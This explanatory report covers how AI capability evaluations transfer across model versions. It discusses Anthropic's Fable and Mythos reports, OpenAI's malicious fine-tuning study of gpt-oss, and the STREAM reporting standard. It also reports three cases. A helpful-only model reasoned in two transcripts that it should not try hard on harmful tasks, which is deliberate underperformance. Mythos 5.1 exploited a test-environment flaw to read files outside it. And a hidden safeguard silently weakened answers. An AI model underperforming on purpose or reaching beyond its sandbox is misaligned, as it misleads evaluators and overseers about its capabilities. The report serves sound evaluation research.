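Whether to use the Fable or the Mythos score depends on the decision. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Opus 5 scored 52.3%. A company choosing between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 can expect Fable to score about 3.5 points higher on such tasks. The 8.6-point gap between Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 is the better measure of how far Anthropic's best weights have improved on Opus 5.

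### The safeguard users could not see

The Centre for AI Security and Safety (CAISS), part of the Norwegian research institute Simula, reviewed the June document. Its *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that Anthropic had added a background measure that lowers performance on advanced tasks without explicitly telling users.

This was true of Fable 5 at launch. In a Hacker News thread on the *System Card*, a commenter quoted Anthropic's original text about requests to help build frontier language models, which said that "these safeguards will not be visible to the user", unlike those for hacking, biology and distillation. Anthropic revised the document on 11 June, two days after publication. According to the revised text, the original safeguard modified the model's capabilities while it was running, and Anthropic has replaced it with a visible fallback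 to Opus. Simula's summary does not say which version CAISS reviewed, and its description no longer matches the revised document.

The summary is also too broad, because Anthropic aimed the measure at a narrow set of tasks, such as building the software for a model's initial training or designing AI chips, rather than at advanced tasks in general. Anthropic had also disclosed the measure in its own document. "Covert" still fairly describes what users experienced, because even someone who had read the document couldn't tell whether the safeguard had weakened a particular answer.

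Anthropic restricts this work out of concern that Fable might speed up other developers who are building equally risky systems, possibly without comparable safeguards. It says it is uncertain how severe this risk is. Its terms of service already forbid using Claude to develop competing models, but a rule without enforcement would mostly hold back the developers who obey it. A visible block would also address these concerns. Hiding the restriction might make it harder to work around, but it also misleads honest users about the quality of the help they are getting.

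A hidden safeguard is much worse for outside researchers than a visible one. Researchers can count refusals, report them and set those tasks aside, but a deliberately weakened answer looks the same as an inability, and the transcripts may not reveal the difference. Anthropic reports that early prototypes of the measure caused repeated reasoning failures, which a tester would naturally take to mean that the model was bad at the task.

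Suppose an outside group had tested Fable 5 on training-software tasks in its first two days and found a success rate of 30%, when the unmodified model could have reached 60%. The 30% would have been a fair estimate of what a customer would get. But it would have badly understated how much Anthropic's models could speed up AI research inside the company, where staff could use Mythos 5. Results on such tasks from those two days need a retest or a warning. Anthropic's own automated tests of AI research used Mythos 5.

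The visible replacement solves the problem only if researchers record it. The API marks a fallback in its response, but researchers whose scaffold saves only the text would attribute Opus's answer to Fable. Harmless tests can also trigger the classifiers, because Anthropic put broad coverage ahead of precision to launch sooner. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls the range of biology questions that Fable passed to Opus 4.8 sometimes comically broad. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 blocks fewer legitimate security requests than Fable 5, so the date of a test matters here too.

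Researchers without partner access also cannot repeat the Mythos tests. Simula says outsiders can't reproduce several of Anthropic's strongest results, partly because some configurations are missing from the public API. For a time they couldn't test either model because, according to Simula, Anthropic shut both down worldwide to comply with a US export-control directive.

### Matching the version to the question

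| Question | Most relevant result |
|---|---|
| What will an ordinary app user get? | Fable, with fallback |
| What will a business get through the API's default settings? | Fable, with blocked tasks counted as failures |
| What can a vetted partner do? | Mythos, with that partner's safeguards |
| What could someone do with stolen weights, or if the safeguards failed? | The better of the helpful-only and Mythos results |

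Using the wrong version would do the most damage on the last question. Classifiers are separate from the weights, so someone who stole the weights could run the model without the classifiers. On ExploitBench, Mythos 5 reached an average of 10.75 stages and Opus 4.8 reached 5.56. Anyone who judged the consequences of a theft by Fable's hacking performance would be using roughly the Opus figure, about half of Mythos 5's score. Anthropic thinks a determined and well-resourced state could have a significant chance of gaining access to Mythos 5's unsafeguarded biological capabilities, for example by stealing the weights.

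The Mythos figure is only a lower bound on what a thief could do with the model, because a thief could train it further (see the next section). If the safeguards fail on Anthropic's own servers, an attacker is more limited, because they could not retrain the model and the safeguards might still work on some requests. The Mythos and helpful-only results are still a better guide to this case than Fable's scores, which apply only if the safeguards work.

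Results about behaviour don't transfer perfectly between the two versions either. In its launch announcement, Anthropic infers that Fable 5 will behave about as well as Mythos 5 because the underlying model is the same. That is reasonable for the turns this model produces. But when Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 with fallback to other models in September, it behaved slightly worse on several measures because the substitute models were less well behaved.

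Helpful-only training can damage performance and may not remove refusals completely. Anthropic had another model grade 2,440 transcripts from tests of dangerous capabilities, 1,700 of which came from the helpful-only version of Mythos 5 on biology tasks. Researchers read the nine that the grader marked as suspicious. In six, the helpful-only model considered refusing but went ahead. In two others, it reasoned that it should not try too hard at the harmful part of the task.

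Eight out of 1,700 is under 0.5%, and Anthropic saw no sign that these thoughts made the work materially worse. It also notes that some of its most important biology tests used harmless tasks, which the model had no reason to refuse. These findings make a large effect from deliberate underperformance unlikely, though a grader that reads transcripts could miss underperformance that the model doesn't reveal in them.

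It also would not detect a loss of skill caused by the training. Anthropic did not directly compare the helpful-only version with the final Mythos 5, but expected their dangerous capabilities to be similar. In September, experts testing the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 found overoptimistic plans and scaling errors, and Anthropic acknowledged that such problems may be worse in that version. Anthropic could check for a gap with little effort by running both versions on harmless biology questions that neither refuses. If the helpful-only version scored five points lower, its results on the dangerous tasks would probably understate what the weights can do.

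## Fine-tuning: OpenAI's tests of its open-weight gpt-oss models

On 5 August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, two open-weight models, meaning that anyone can download the weights and train them further. Before the release, OpenAI trained the larger model to be as capable as possible in two dangerous fields, biology and hacking, and tested the result. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe this experiment in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* and call the method malicious fine-tuning.

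### Why testing the released version is not enough

A company that serves a closed model can block requests, watch for misuse and withdraw the model, but no company can do this with copies on other people's computers. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), malicious users of an open model can train it for harmful tasks, remove the code that blocks such tasks, or undo its safety training. Attackers can use the released version of an open-weight model or any fine-tuned version they can make or download, so a test of the released version covers only one of the configurations available to them.

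Wallace and colleagues criticise reports on earlier open models for measuring only how often the released version refuses. This measure can be misleading. In their own tests, the released gpt-oss-120b scored 0% on Gryphon Free Response, a set of long-form questions about creating biological threats, because it refused to answer. After malicious fine-tuning, it scored above the human expert baseline of about 20%.

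Users can also change a model's behaviour by accident. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) warns that fine-tuning on common, harmless datasets can weaken safety training. A company that fine-tunes an open model on its own documents therefore can't assume the refusal rates reported by the developer still hold.

### What OpenAI trained and tested

OpenAI used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. It first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which produced a helpful-only version that almost never refused and lost little general ability. It then trained one version on biology, with access to a web browser, and another on capture-the-flag challenges, which are hacking puzzles in which the solver must find a hidden piece of text.

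Wallace and colleagues tested whether either version came close to "High", a level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities. In biology, a model is High if it gives novices meaningful help creating known biological threats, beyond what they could get elsewhere. The framework also covers AI self-improvement, but the researchers left it out because they thought gpt-oss was far from High in that area and fine-tuning was unlikely to bring it much closer.

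OpenAI compared the fine-tuned models with o3, which it had judged to be below High capability. It used a helpful-only version of o3 for the biology tests and the ordinary version, which refused only 0.7% of the time, for the hacking tests. It also tested three open models from other developers on biology: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

| Test | Human baseline | Fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b | Compared with o3 |
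|---|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response | About 20% (experts) | Above the baseline | Lower |
| Tacit Knowledge (unwritten laboratory know-how) | 63% (80th-percentile expert); 80% (experts' most common answers) | Between the two | Within about one point |
| ProtocolQA (errors in published lab procedures) | 42% (median expert) | Below the baseline | Lower |
| TroubleshootingBench (errors in unpublished lab procedures) | 36.4% (80th-percentile expert) | Below the baseline | Lower |
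| Professional capture-the-flag challenges | None | Slightly above the released version | Three points lower |
| Five simulated networks | None | 0% without hints | Also 0% |

The sources differ on whether fine-tuned gpt-oss or o3 scored higher on Tacit Knowledge. Wallace and colleagues write that gpt-oss beat o3 by one point, but OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) puts o3 first. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) gives o3 a lead of 1.2 points. The difference is too small to affect the study's conclusions.

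Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and adding the browser. Neither helped with hacking, since the released model never refused those tests and browsing found something useful in only 4% of attempts. The hacking version mostly failed for general reasons, such as managing its time badly, misusing tools or giving up too early. Imitating solutions from a precursor of o3, or choosing the best of several actions at each step, added no more than four points.

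The study also estimated what repeated attempts would achieve. The formula in the section on compute assumes that attempts are independent, but a model that fails once is often likely to fail again for the same reason. Wallace and colleagues therefore used

chance of success in *k* attempts = 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*k*^α)

where α measures how much each new attempt adds. If α is 1, the attempts are independent. If α is 0.5 and *p* is 5%, 100 attempts are worth only ten independent ones, and the chance of success is 40% instead of 99%. With values fitted to their data, the authors estimated that reaching 75% on the professional challenges would take 367 attempts. They think this many might be feasible for a well-resourced attacker who searches public code for flaws in private, but would probably deter someone trying to go unnoticed on a live network.

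### From the scores to the release

OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in biology or hacking even after malicious fine-tuning, and that releasing it would not significantly advance what open models could do in biology. Wallace and colleagues say their results contributed to the decision to release the model.

The case for the first conclusion is partly indirect. OpenAI had placed o3 below High, and the fine-tuned model generally did no better than o3. This is reasonable evidence if the tests measure the right skills and OpenAI classified o3 correctly. In biology, however, the classification seems to depend heavily on laboratory troubleshooting. METR (2025), which reviewed the study's methods, notes that o3 already exceeded expert baselines on three of the four biology tests OpenAI first used, all except ProtocolQA. One outside recommendation was to drop ProtocolQA from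 the thresholds because it covers real troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI kept it, arguing that dropping it would leave a major gap.

The second conclusion rests on a comparison in which OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss but not the other three models. It also ran those three without a browser in its main biology tests. At least one of them still came close to the fine-tuned gpt-oss on most of the tests. Equal treatment would probably have made the other models look stronger, so this difference supports OpenAI's case. But the comparison also depended on timing, because Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out while the study was under way. Before that, OpenAI had mainly compared gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1-0528, which scored three to five points lower on average on tests from the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, even with a browser.

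Wallace and colleagues warn that a rule permitting any release that adds little to existing open models could let a long series of small steps reach High capability. They recommend judging absolute risk as well.

### What the study discloses and withholds

| Detail | Disclosed | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| Version | A near-final snapshot of gpt-oss-120b | Fine-tuning results for the final release or for gpt-oss-20b |
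| Data | The kinds of data, the names of the public datasets, and the number of hacking challenges (264) | OpenAI's internal datasets and the proportions of the biology mixture |
| Method | The type of training and its aims | The settings and length of the training |
| Compute | The budget of the imagined attacker | The amount OpenAI used |
| Tools | A browser with solution sites blocked, and a terminal with hacking software | Little that matters for transfer |
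| Criterion for High | A description in words | The scores that would count as High |

Wallace and colleagues describe the training only in general terms and keep the fine-tuned weights private because, they say, the details could help people who want to do the same thing. This is a good reason to withhold the training settings and the weights, and readers can judge most transfers without either. It is a much weaker reason to withhold the amount of compute, since knowing it would give an attacker little help.

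The most serious omission for judging transfer is the amount of compute used for fine-tuning. OpenAI assumed a skilled attacker with a budget in the millions of dollars, but didn't report whether its experiment used most of that budget or a small fraction. According to the model card, the original training of gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, which would cost about $4 million at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. A budget of millions is therefore very generous for additional training.

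### What outside reviewers could check

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review the method. It received 22 recommendations and acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that reviewers had marked as urgent. In response, it added training data on debugging laboratory procedures and created TroubleshootingBench. It also corrected a version of ProtocolQA that had overestimated performance and reran all the models.

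METR sent 17 of the recommendations. It considers five of its six urgent ones implemented, but considers the sixth, which asked for clear criteria for High, only partly addressed. OpenAI told METR that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry but did not share them or the reasoning behind them. Outsiders can therefore check whether gpt-oss scored below o3, but not how far either model was from High.

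In the review, OpenAI considered only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve METR's published account. At OpenAI's request, METR removed a reference to differences between the draft and the published study, though METR says its conclusions did not change.

None of the reviewers repeated the training. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that few organisations outside the major AI companies have the necessary infrastructure and expertise. SecureBio ran its own tests on a fine-tuned version and found it generally better than DeepSeek R1-0528 but less reliable than o3. These tests are independent evidence about the model OpenAI produced, but they don't show whether another team could have trained a more dangerous one.

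### Weaker attackers, later methods and other models

The disclosed details best support applying the findings to someone with the same weights but less money, data and skill than OpenAI. OpenAI used its most effective internal training techniques, so that person is unlikely to get better results from training with 2025 methods. The study also reports scores for a version with only its refusals removed, which is probably the closest match for an attacker who only removes refusals. The results are also a rough ceiling for gpt-oss-20b, because it is a smaller model from the same family.

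This ceiling applies mainly to training. Wallace and colleagues used simple scaffolds, and they acknowledge that more elaborate ones, or combining gpt-oss with other models, could raise performance. An attacker also doesn't have to train the model themselves. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively and publishes the new weights. A novice who downloaded those weights would benefit from the start-up's budget and expertise. OpenAI's assumptions about the attacker exclude this case, and METR was not asked to assess it.

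The results don't set an upper limit on what later methods could achieve. The weights of gpt-oss will stay as they were in August 2025, but training techniques, scaffolds and tools will improve and computing will get cheaper, so the best score an attacker can reach may rise after release. Anyone can retest the same weights years later, which is impossible with a closed model once its developer withdraws it. But if a retest shows that gpt-oss has become dangerous, OpenAI cannot recall it. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), an article on the governance of open models, describes them as having "no undo button".

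The comparison with other open models will also go out of date, but gpt-oss will matter less as it does, because attackers gain less from gpt-oss as stronger open models appear. A retest that found it more capable than OpenAI had thought would change little if everyone could already download a better model.

The results also don't transfer to larger open models, or to ones that have had less training. OpenAI had already given gpt-oss extensive reinforcement learning before the experiment, which is one reason additional training on hacking achieved so little. In METR's GPT-4 experiment, by contrast, OpenAI's post-training raised the score from 5% to 30%. If a developer releases a capable model with little post-training, others can improve it much more by training it further, so it would be dangerous to conclude from this study that malicious fine-tuning generally gains only a few points.

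### Testing open models in 2026

By August 2026, expert advice on assessing open models included malicious fine-tuning. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that a worst-case assessment of an open model requires it, but adds that nobody yet knows how to estimate the worst case rigorously. OpenAI's experiment does not seem to have become routine by February, when *Beyond the Binary* criticized the lack of advance evaluation and warned that people might therefore notice a dangerous threshold only after a model had crossed it and been misused.

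Evaluators also still lack risk thresholds specific to open models, according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, published in November. The framework argues that open models need a different safety margin because developers can do little after release. OpenAI judged gpt-oss against High, a level it also uses for closed models, which it can add safeguards to later.

Research on tamper resistance, which aims to make models harder to retrain for harm, reports fine-tuning more informatively. The *Singapore Consensus* cites a finding that the best methods for removing dangerous knowledge from a finished model withstand only several hundred steps of hostile training. It also cites an experiment in which filtering such knowledge out of the original training data made a model over ten times more resistant than methods applied afterwards. (OpenAI had filtered harmful material,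 especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, out of gpt-oss's original training data. It had also roughly halved several biology datasets, and saw no substantial effect.) These results show how much retraining a model can withstand, which a single score after fine-tuning does not. OpenAI could have published the model's scores at different amounts of fine-tuning compute without revealing the training settings. A reader could then estimate what an attacker with a hundredth of OpenAI's compute would achieve, and see whether performance was still rising when OpenAI stopped.

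## What developers' model reports disclose: three reports scored against the STREAM standard

Apart from some legal duties, which a later section covers, developers choose how much detail to put in a model report. Researchers can check whether a report includes enough by using STREAM, the reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities. In October 2025, three of STREAM's authors used it to grade the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each report contained useful details that the others lacked, but none met the criterion for describing elicitation.

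### How STREAM works

McCaslin and colleagues published the first version in August 2025. Most of them work at METR, at Stanford University, at the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, or at GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance. They revised their drafts after comments from 23 outside experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. This version covers only benchmarks in chemistry and biology, though they think it would be fairly easy to extend to fields such as hacking. It has 28 criteria in six categories:

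- Threat relevance (three criteria): what danger the test relates to, which scores would rule a capability in or out, and a sample question with an answer.
- Test construction, grading and scoring (nine): the number and format of the questions, who wrote the answer key, and how people or models graded the answers.
- Model elicitation (three): the version tested, the safeguards that were active, and the methods of elicitation.
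- Model performance (three): average or maximum scores, their uncertainty, and results under alternative conditions.
- Baseline performance (five): how human experts did on the same test, or some other point of comparison.
- Results interpretation (five): the developer's conclusions, what evidence would have changed them, how performance might improve in the coming months, how long staff had to consider the results, and any disagreements among them.

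Graders give each evaluation one point, half a point or nothing on each criterion, but they apply the interpretation criteria once to the whole report. For half a point, the report must include every item on a minimum list. For a full point, it must also include all or most of a longer list. Only information in the report itself counts, so a human baseline that appears only in the benchmark's original paper earns nothing.

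McCaslin and colleagues consider a report sufficient for independent scrutiny only if it earns full points on every criterion. Under this strict rule, a report could fail for omitting how its human experts were recruited, even if it gave every detail a reader needs to judge whether the findings transfer.

### The criteria that matter most for transfer

The three elicitation criteria and the one on alternative conditions cover most of the six details from the first section.

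| Criterion | Minimum (half a point) | Full credit |
|---|---|---|
| Version tested | Which versions the evaluators used for each test, whether any was identical to the released one, and whether each had the full set of safeguards or a reduced one | If they tested only other versions, an estimate of how those differ in capability from the released one; otherwise the minimum is enough |
| Safeguards active | Which safeguards were on during each test, and whether the evaluators tried to bypass them or used a version with weaker ones | How rigorous the bypass attempts were, or why there were none; where relevant, how far refusals affected the result |
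| Elicitation methods | A list covering prompts, the way of sampling answers, tools, scaffold and any fine-tuning | A detailed account, including how the evaluators designed the prompts, the fine-tuning data, limits on time or tokens, and settings such as temperature |
| Alternative conditions | Results with major changes, such as different safeguards or tools, or a statement that the evaluators ran no such tests | Clearly labelled summary statistics, or an explanation of why there were no such tests |

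The estimate of capability difference in the first row can be rough. McCaslin and colleagues accept a short description in words, or a comparison of the two versions on another benchmark. Even one such sentence would have been a useful warning in a case like o3, where the tested preview and the released model had different weights.

STREAM lists the token limit only under full credit, so a report can earn half a point for elicitation without stating it. In UK AISI's tests, that limit decided whether any model finished The Last Ones. A developer could also earn full credit for elicitation without giving the date of the test, although McCaslin and colleagues include timestamps in their example of good reporting.

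In the example of results under alternative conditions, an invented model scores 47.3% in the standard set-up and 52.6% with additional scaffolding. With the same scaffolding, a higher resource limit and the best of five answers, it scores 63.7%. The first two scores each have a margin of error of about five points, so the difference between them has a margin of about seven, and the 5.3-point gain from scaffolding could be due to chance. The last step changes both the resource limit and the number of answers, so the results don't show how much of the extra 11 points to expect for an attacker who can run the model for longer but can't tell which of five answers is best.

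STREAM measures reporting, not the quality of the tests. The invented study of model M from the first section could earn full points on all four criteria despite its poor elicitation. The group would have to state that M was the public version with its ordinary safeguards, that it refused 15 of the 50 tasks, and that nobody tried to get round the refusals because the study concerned ordinary users. The group would also have to describe the default prompt and its source, give the 4,000-token limit and the temperature, state that M had no tools, and explain why no other conditions were run. Readers would then know that the 20% result was a weak lower bound and would not mistake it for M's limit.

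### Three reports from spring 2025

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) made the October comparison in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* For most evaluations, two of them graded every criterion separately and recorded their reasons. All three then met to settle disagreements, by consensus where possible and occasionally by majority vote. For lack of time, only one of them did the first grading of the Gemini report. They sent their judgments to the three companies' safety teams, invited objections, and considered these before finalising the grades.

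The table shows how many applicable criteria each report met at least partly. The totals differ because some criteria apply only to certain tests. For example, a multiple-choice test needs no description of how graders judged the answers.

| Model report | Evaluation | Criteria at least partly met |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | ProtocolQA (errors in laboratory procedures) | 11 of 20 |
| o3 | Long-form questions on biological threats | 8 of 22 |
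| Claude 4 | Part of LAB-Bench, a set of biology research tasks (the report's highest count) | 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | A virology test and a test of knowledge related to weapons of mass destruction (the report's highest count) | 5 of 19 |

Reed and colleagues also recorded the best grade that any evaluation in the three reports achieved on each criterion. Of 23 criteria, 16 were at least partly met by some evaluation, including eight that were fully met. (The total is presumably 23 rather than 28 because some criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automated graders.) A developer that combined the best practices from all three reports would have scored much higher than any of them did on a single evaluation.

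No report met the other seven criteria, which include providing a sample question, the evidence that would have changed the developer's conclusions, and the elicitation methods. Since 16 and seven account for all 23 criteria, the reports apparently missed even the minimum for elicitation on every test. Reed and colleagues acknowledge that many model reports give some basic information about elicitation. That may be enough to tell whether a model could browse the web, for example, but not whether someone else could easily get a higher score.

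These counts probably reflect the industry's better reporting in early 2025. Reed and colleagues chose reports that were already among the most detailed, and some other companies had published no report for their main model or too little to grade. But all three reports came out before STREAM existed, so the developers could not have used it as a checklist. The graders had also helped write the standard, and they accept that reasonable people could grade some items differently.

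The counts also weight every criterion equally. The nine criteria on test construction, grading and scoring help a reader judge whether the test was sound, but not whether its result applies to a version of the model with tools. A reader judging transfer could learn more from a report with five well-chosen details than from one with eleven others.

A sample question isn't part of the configuration, but leaving it out makes it harder to judge whether a finding transfers. Anthropic's Claude 4 report describes a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons. Reed and colleagues point out that readers can't tell whether these questions require recalling facts or planning a procedure. If they mostly require recall, a high score is weak evidence that the model could guide someone through laboratory work. The test is also small, so a score of 50% would have a margin of error of about 17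 percentage points.

### The same virology test in two formats

All three reports included a version of SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, which asks models to troubleshoot virology experiments. For the o3 report, OpenAI used a single-answer multiple-choice format, and both o3 and the earlier o1 scored 59%. A reader of that report would have concluded that OpenAI's models were not improving at this task.

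SecureBio recommends a harder format, in which the model has to identify every correct option. When SecureBio tested the two models that way, o3 scored nine points higher.

| Format | o1 | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Pick one answer (OpenAI's report) | 59% | 59% |
| Identify all correct answers (SecureBio) | 35% | 44% |

Guessing helps much less in the harder format, where a question can have more than one correct answer. With five options and a single correct answer, a random guess is right 20% of the time. There are 31 ways to choose one or more of the five options, so a random guess in the harder format is right about 3% of the time.

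The harder format can also magnify small differences between models. Suppose each question has five options and a model judges each option correctly with probability *q*, independently of the others. Its chance of getting the whole question right is

*q*^5

A model with *q* = 0.81 would score 35%, and one with *q* = 0.85 would score 44%. On these simplified assumptions, o3's nine-point lead would come from being only four percentage points more accurate on individual options. The two formats therefore give different results on whether o3 improved, and the harder one doesn't definitively measure how much.

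Reed and colleagues suggest that scores on the easier format may have reached a ceiling, so that even a better model would score no higher. This is possible, but 59% would be a low ceiling, and they don't show that one exists. OpenAI also used an early variant of the test with slightly different questions, which could explain part of the discrepancy but seems unlikely to hide a nine-point gap completely.

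OpenAI disclosed that it had used the single-answer format, and SecureBio published its recommendation only after the o3 report came out. But OpenAI did not explain how the format might affect the result, although it gave a clear explanation of this kind for ProtocolQA, which it had changed from multiple choice to open-ended questions.

The answer format is part of the task rather than the configuration in the first section's notation. A reader who knew o3's exact version, tools and token limit could still have concluded that o3 was no better than o1. The format also matters for transfer to real work, because someone with a failed experiment doesn't get a list of options that includes the answer.

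Comparisons with people can go wrong in the same way. Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro report compared the model only with earlier Gemini models, which shows improvement but not whether its level of capability is worrying. Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts. Gemini beat the experts on three of six tests, and on the other three the scores were plausibly too close to show which did better. On the virology test, however, the experts had taken a harder format than Gemini did, as Reed and colleagues note, so the comparison favors Gemini.

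### Wider surveys

Three reports on one field can't show what is typical. Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, looked at 20 evaluation reports published between 2023 and 2025, including papers and model reports from developers and reports from outside evaluators such as METR and UK AISI. They scored each report from 0 to 2 on nine kinds of information, where 1 means minimal and 2 means comprehensive.

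| Kind of information | Average score |
|---|---|
| Limitations | 1.30 |
| What the evaluators tested | 1.25 |
| How they tested it | 1.15 |
| Reasons for their choices | 1.10 |
| Review and communication | 1.10 |
| Who the evaluators were | 0.75 |
| Assumptions | 0.56 |
| Access and resources | 0.35 |
| Integrity (selection and payment of evaluators) | 0.15 |

The low score for access and resources matters most here, because this criterion covers whether evaluators could test the model without safeguards and how much time and compute they had. Only seven of the 20 reports gave any of this information, and all seven got the minimal score. All 20 described how the evaluators tested the model, but only three did so comprehensively.

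Staufer and colleagues also looked for obsolescence criteria, which state what would make a finding out of date, such as substantial fine-tuning, a change to another part of the system, or use in a new setting. None of the 20 reports included any, although such criteria would give readers direct guidance on transfer from the people who know the test best.

Reporting also varied within a single company, as four Google DeepMind documents had average scores ranging from 0.56 to 1.44 across the nine kinds of information. The seven reports by outside evaluators averaged about 1.0 and the 13 by developers about 0.8, so independence alone did not lead to full reporting. The scale is coarse, since a passing mention and a fairly good account can both get a 1.

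In *Evaluation Cards*, Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues (2026) surveyed individual scores instead of whole reports, on a much larger scale. Their public database combines results from leaderboards, testing software and other sources, and covers 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results (101,843 in the abstract and 101,955 in the main text). They checked whether each combination of model, benchmark and metric was reported with the temperature and maximum number of tokens and, for tests of agents, also the scaffold, the evaluation plan and the evaluation's limits.

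Of 50,461 combinations, 96.5% lacked at least one of these settings. The token maximum was missing from 95.6% and the temperature from 93.9%. For tests of agents, the plan and the limits were always missing. For 180 pairs of a model and a benchmark, the database has results from both the developer and an outside evaluator. The developers' entries for these pairs contained none of the basic settings, and the outside evaluators' entries contained 16.6% of them.

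The gap is probably real, but the database may exaggerate it. A setting can be missing because the evaluator never published it, or because the software that filled the database didn't find it in a footnote or an appendix. In the smaller check by McFadyen and colleagues, 69% of sources gave no token limit, which is bad but clearly better than the database's 95.6%. The two samples differ, and a few leaderboards with thousands of entries can dominate a count of results. When a field is empty for every test of an agent, the database's collection method is likely part of the reason.

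Ghosh and colleagues also found that 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party. They could compare different organisations' scores on the same metric in 181 cases, and the scores differed by more than their 5% threshold in 94 of these (52%). The threshold doesn't account for chance, which alone could produce such a gap on a small test. Still, if two organisations often get noticeably different scores for what appears to be the same model on the same benchmark, readers need the settings to find out why. If only one source reports a score and it omits the settings, readers may not notice a problem.

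### Model reports in 2026

In 2025, Reed and colleagues had the impression that model reports had become more detailed over time. In 2026, CAISS compared Anthropic's June report on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with four earlier Anthropic reports and with reports from OpenAI and Google. CAISS did not test the models, and its published summary describes the findings in words rather than scores, so they can't be compared directly with the STREAM counts.

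According to Simula, the Anthropic results that outsiders can't reproduce also depend on internal testing software, private methods or large compute budgets. CAISS found similar practices at OpenAI and Google. It rated Anthropic above both companies on comparisons with other models and on contamination (when a model has seen test questions or answers during training), but found that Anthropic had stopped disclosing some details about contaminated training data.

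CAISS also criticised how Anthropic presented Mythos 5's declines from earlier models on some safety measures, including resistance to malicious instructions hidden in its input. Anthropic reported these declines, but CAISS thought it did so quietly, under a reassuring headline. This would have little effect on a STREAM score, because most of the criteria concern whether a detail is present, not how easy it is to notice.

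Prominent disclosure matters more in longer reports. Anthropic's September report is more than 200 pages long, according to the review *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, so a reader could easily miss one of the report's two conflicting statements about which snapshot was used for the biology tests. STREAM's minimum requires a clear label for each evaluation, so a general statement at the start would not be enough even if it were correct.

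Reporting is better for Toolathlon, the benchmark of office and data tasks in the same report. Toolathlon falls outside STREAM's subject area, but the standard's elicitation criteria apply equally well to office work. Anthropic states that it tested Fable 5.1 with its classifiers on, which is the version customers use. It also reports how many attempts involved a substitute model and how many the classifiers ended. STREAM requires this kind of count for full credit, and the earlier section's calculation of how far the safeguards could have moved the score relies on it.

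The third criterion concerns the prompts, tools, scaffold and token limit. The number of attempts, three for each task, is only a small part of this information, and counts of blocked attempts can't replace the rest. Fable 5.1 could score well below the published figure for a customer whose software gives it worse tools than Anthropic's did, even if no classifier ever triggered.

In the September report, Terminal-Bench 4.0 is a better example of reporting alternative conditions than Toolathlon. Anthropic gives separate Terminal-Bench 4.0 scores for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, so readers can estimate how much the safeguards lower performance on those tasks. Readers can't do this for Toolathlon because Anthropic reports only a single score, for Fable 5.1.

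Reports should also describe the test environment, as STREAM's minimum for tests of agents requires. Anthropic discloses that an outside partner saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in a test environment to read files outside it, and rates the incident as low severity. If a model can read files it shouldn't, readers have to consider whether it found an answer instead of working one out.

### Why developers leave details out

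The usual explanations for omissions come mostly from researchers, not developers. One is time pressure. McCaslin and colleagues describe developers writing model reports on aggressive commercial schedules, with several teams under intense pressure. In interviews for *Audit Cards*, Staufer and colleagues heard that reports leave out details about the evaluators because their writers lack time or think the technical details are enough to show quality.

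McCaslin and colleagues reply that many criteria need only a few sentences, and they provide a three-page template. This is convincing for the configuration, because evaluators must choose a model version, a set of tools and a token limit before they can run a test, and reporting these only requires writing them down. Time pressure is a much better reason for not running a test under several conditions, and a developer can earn full credit under STREAM by explaining why it tested only one condition.

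Misuse is a more serious concern. Reed and colleagues suggest that developers may withhold elicitation details because these could help attackers or have commercial value. Under STREAM, a developer can omit sensitive information without losing points if it shares the information with an independent party, such as a government AI security institute, and includes that party's statement in the report. The developer can also redact part of a detail and publish the rest.

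When a model fails a test for a dangerous capability, an outside institute's confirmation that the developer tried hard to elicit it gives readers more reason to think the model lacks it. But they still can't work out what would happen with more tokens or different tools unless the report gives the original limits. Misuse is rarely a good reason to leave those limits out. A prompt that gets past a model's refusals could help an attacker, but it wouldn't help them to know that the model had no web access and could use a million tokens.

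Outside evaluators can also publish more themselves. SecureBio has published reports on models it tested before release, including GPT-5.5, and plans to continue where this helps transparency. These reports give readers a second account of a model, but they cover SecureBio's tests and don't include the settings the developer used in its own tests.

Contamination is the main worry about publishing test questions. Later models may learn the answers in training, and their scores will then overstate their ability. Reed and colleagues reply that publishing one sample question carries far less risk than publishing the whole test, and that developers can redact dangerous details such as the name of a pathogen, as OpenAI did in a 2024 study. On Anthropic's private test, one question would be 3% of the total, and Anthropic could drop it from later scoring. Developers can also disclose the model version,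 the tools and the budget without this risk, because none of these reveals an answer.

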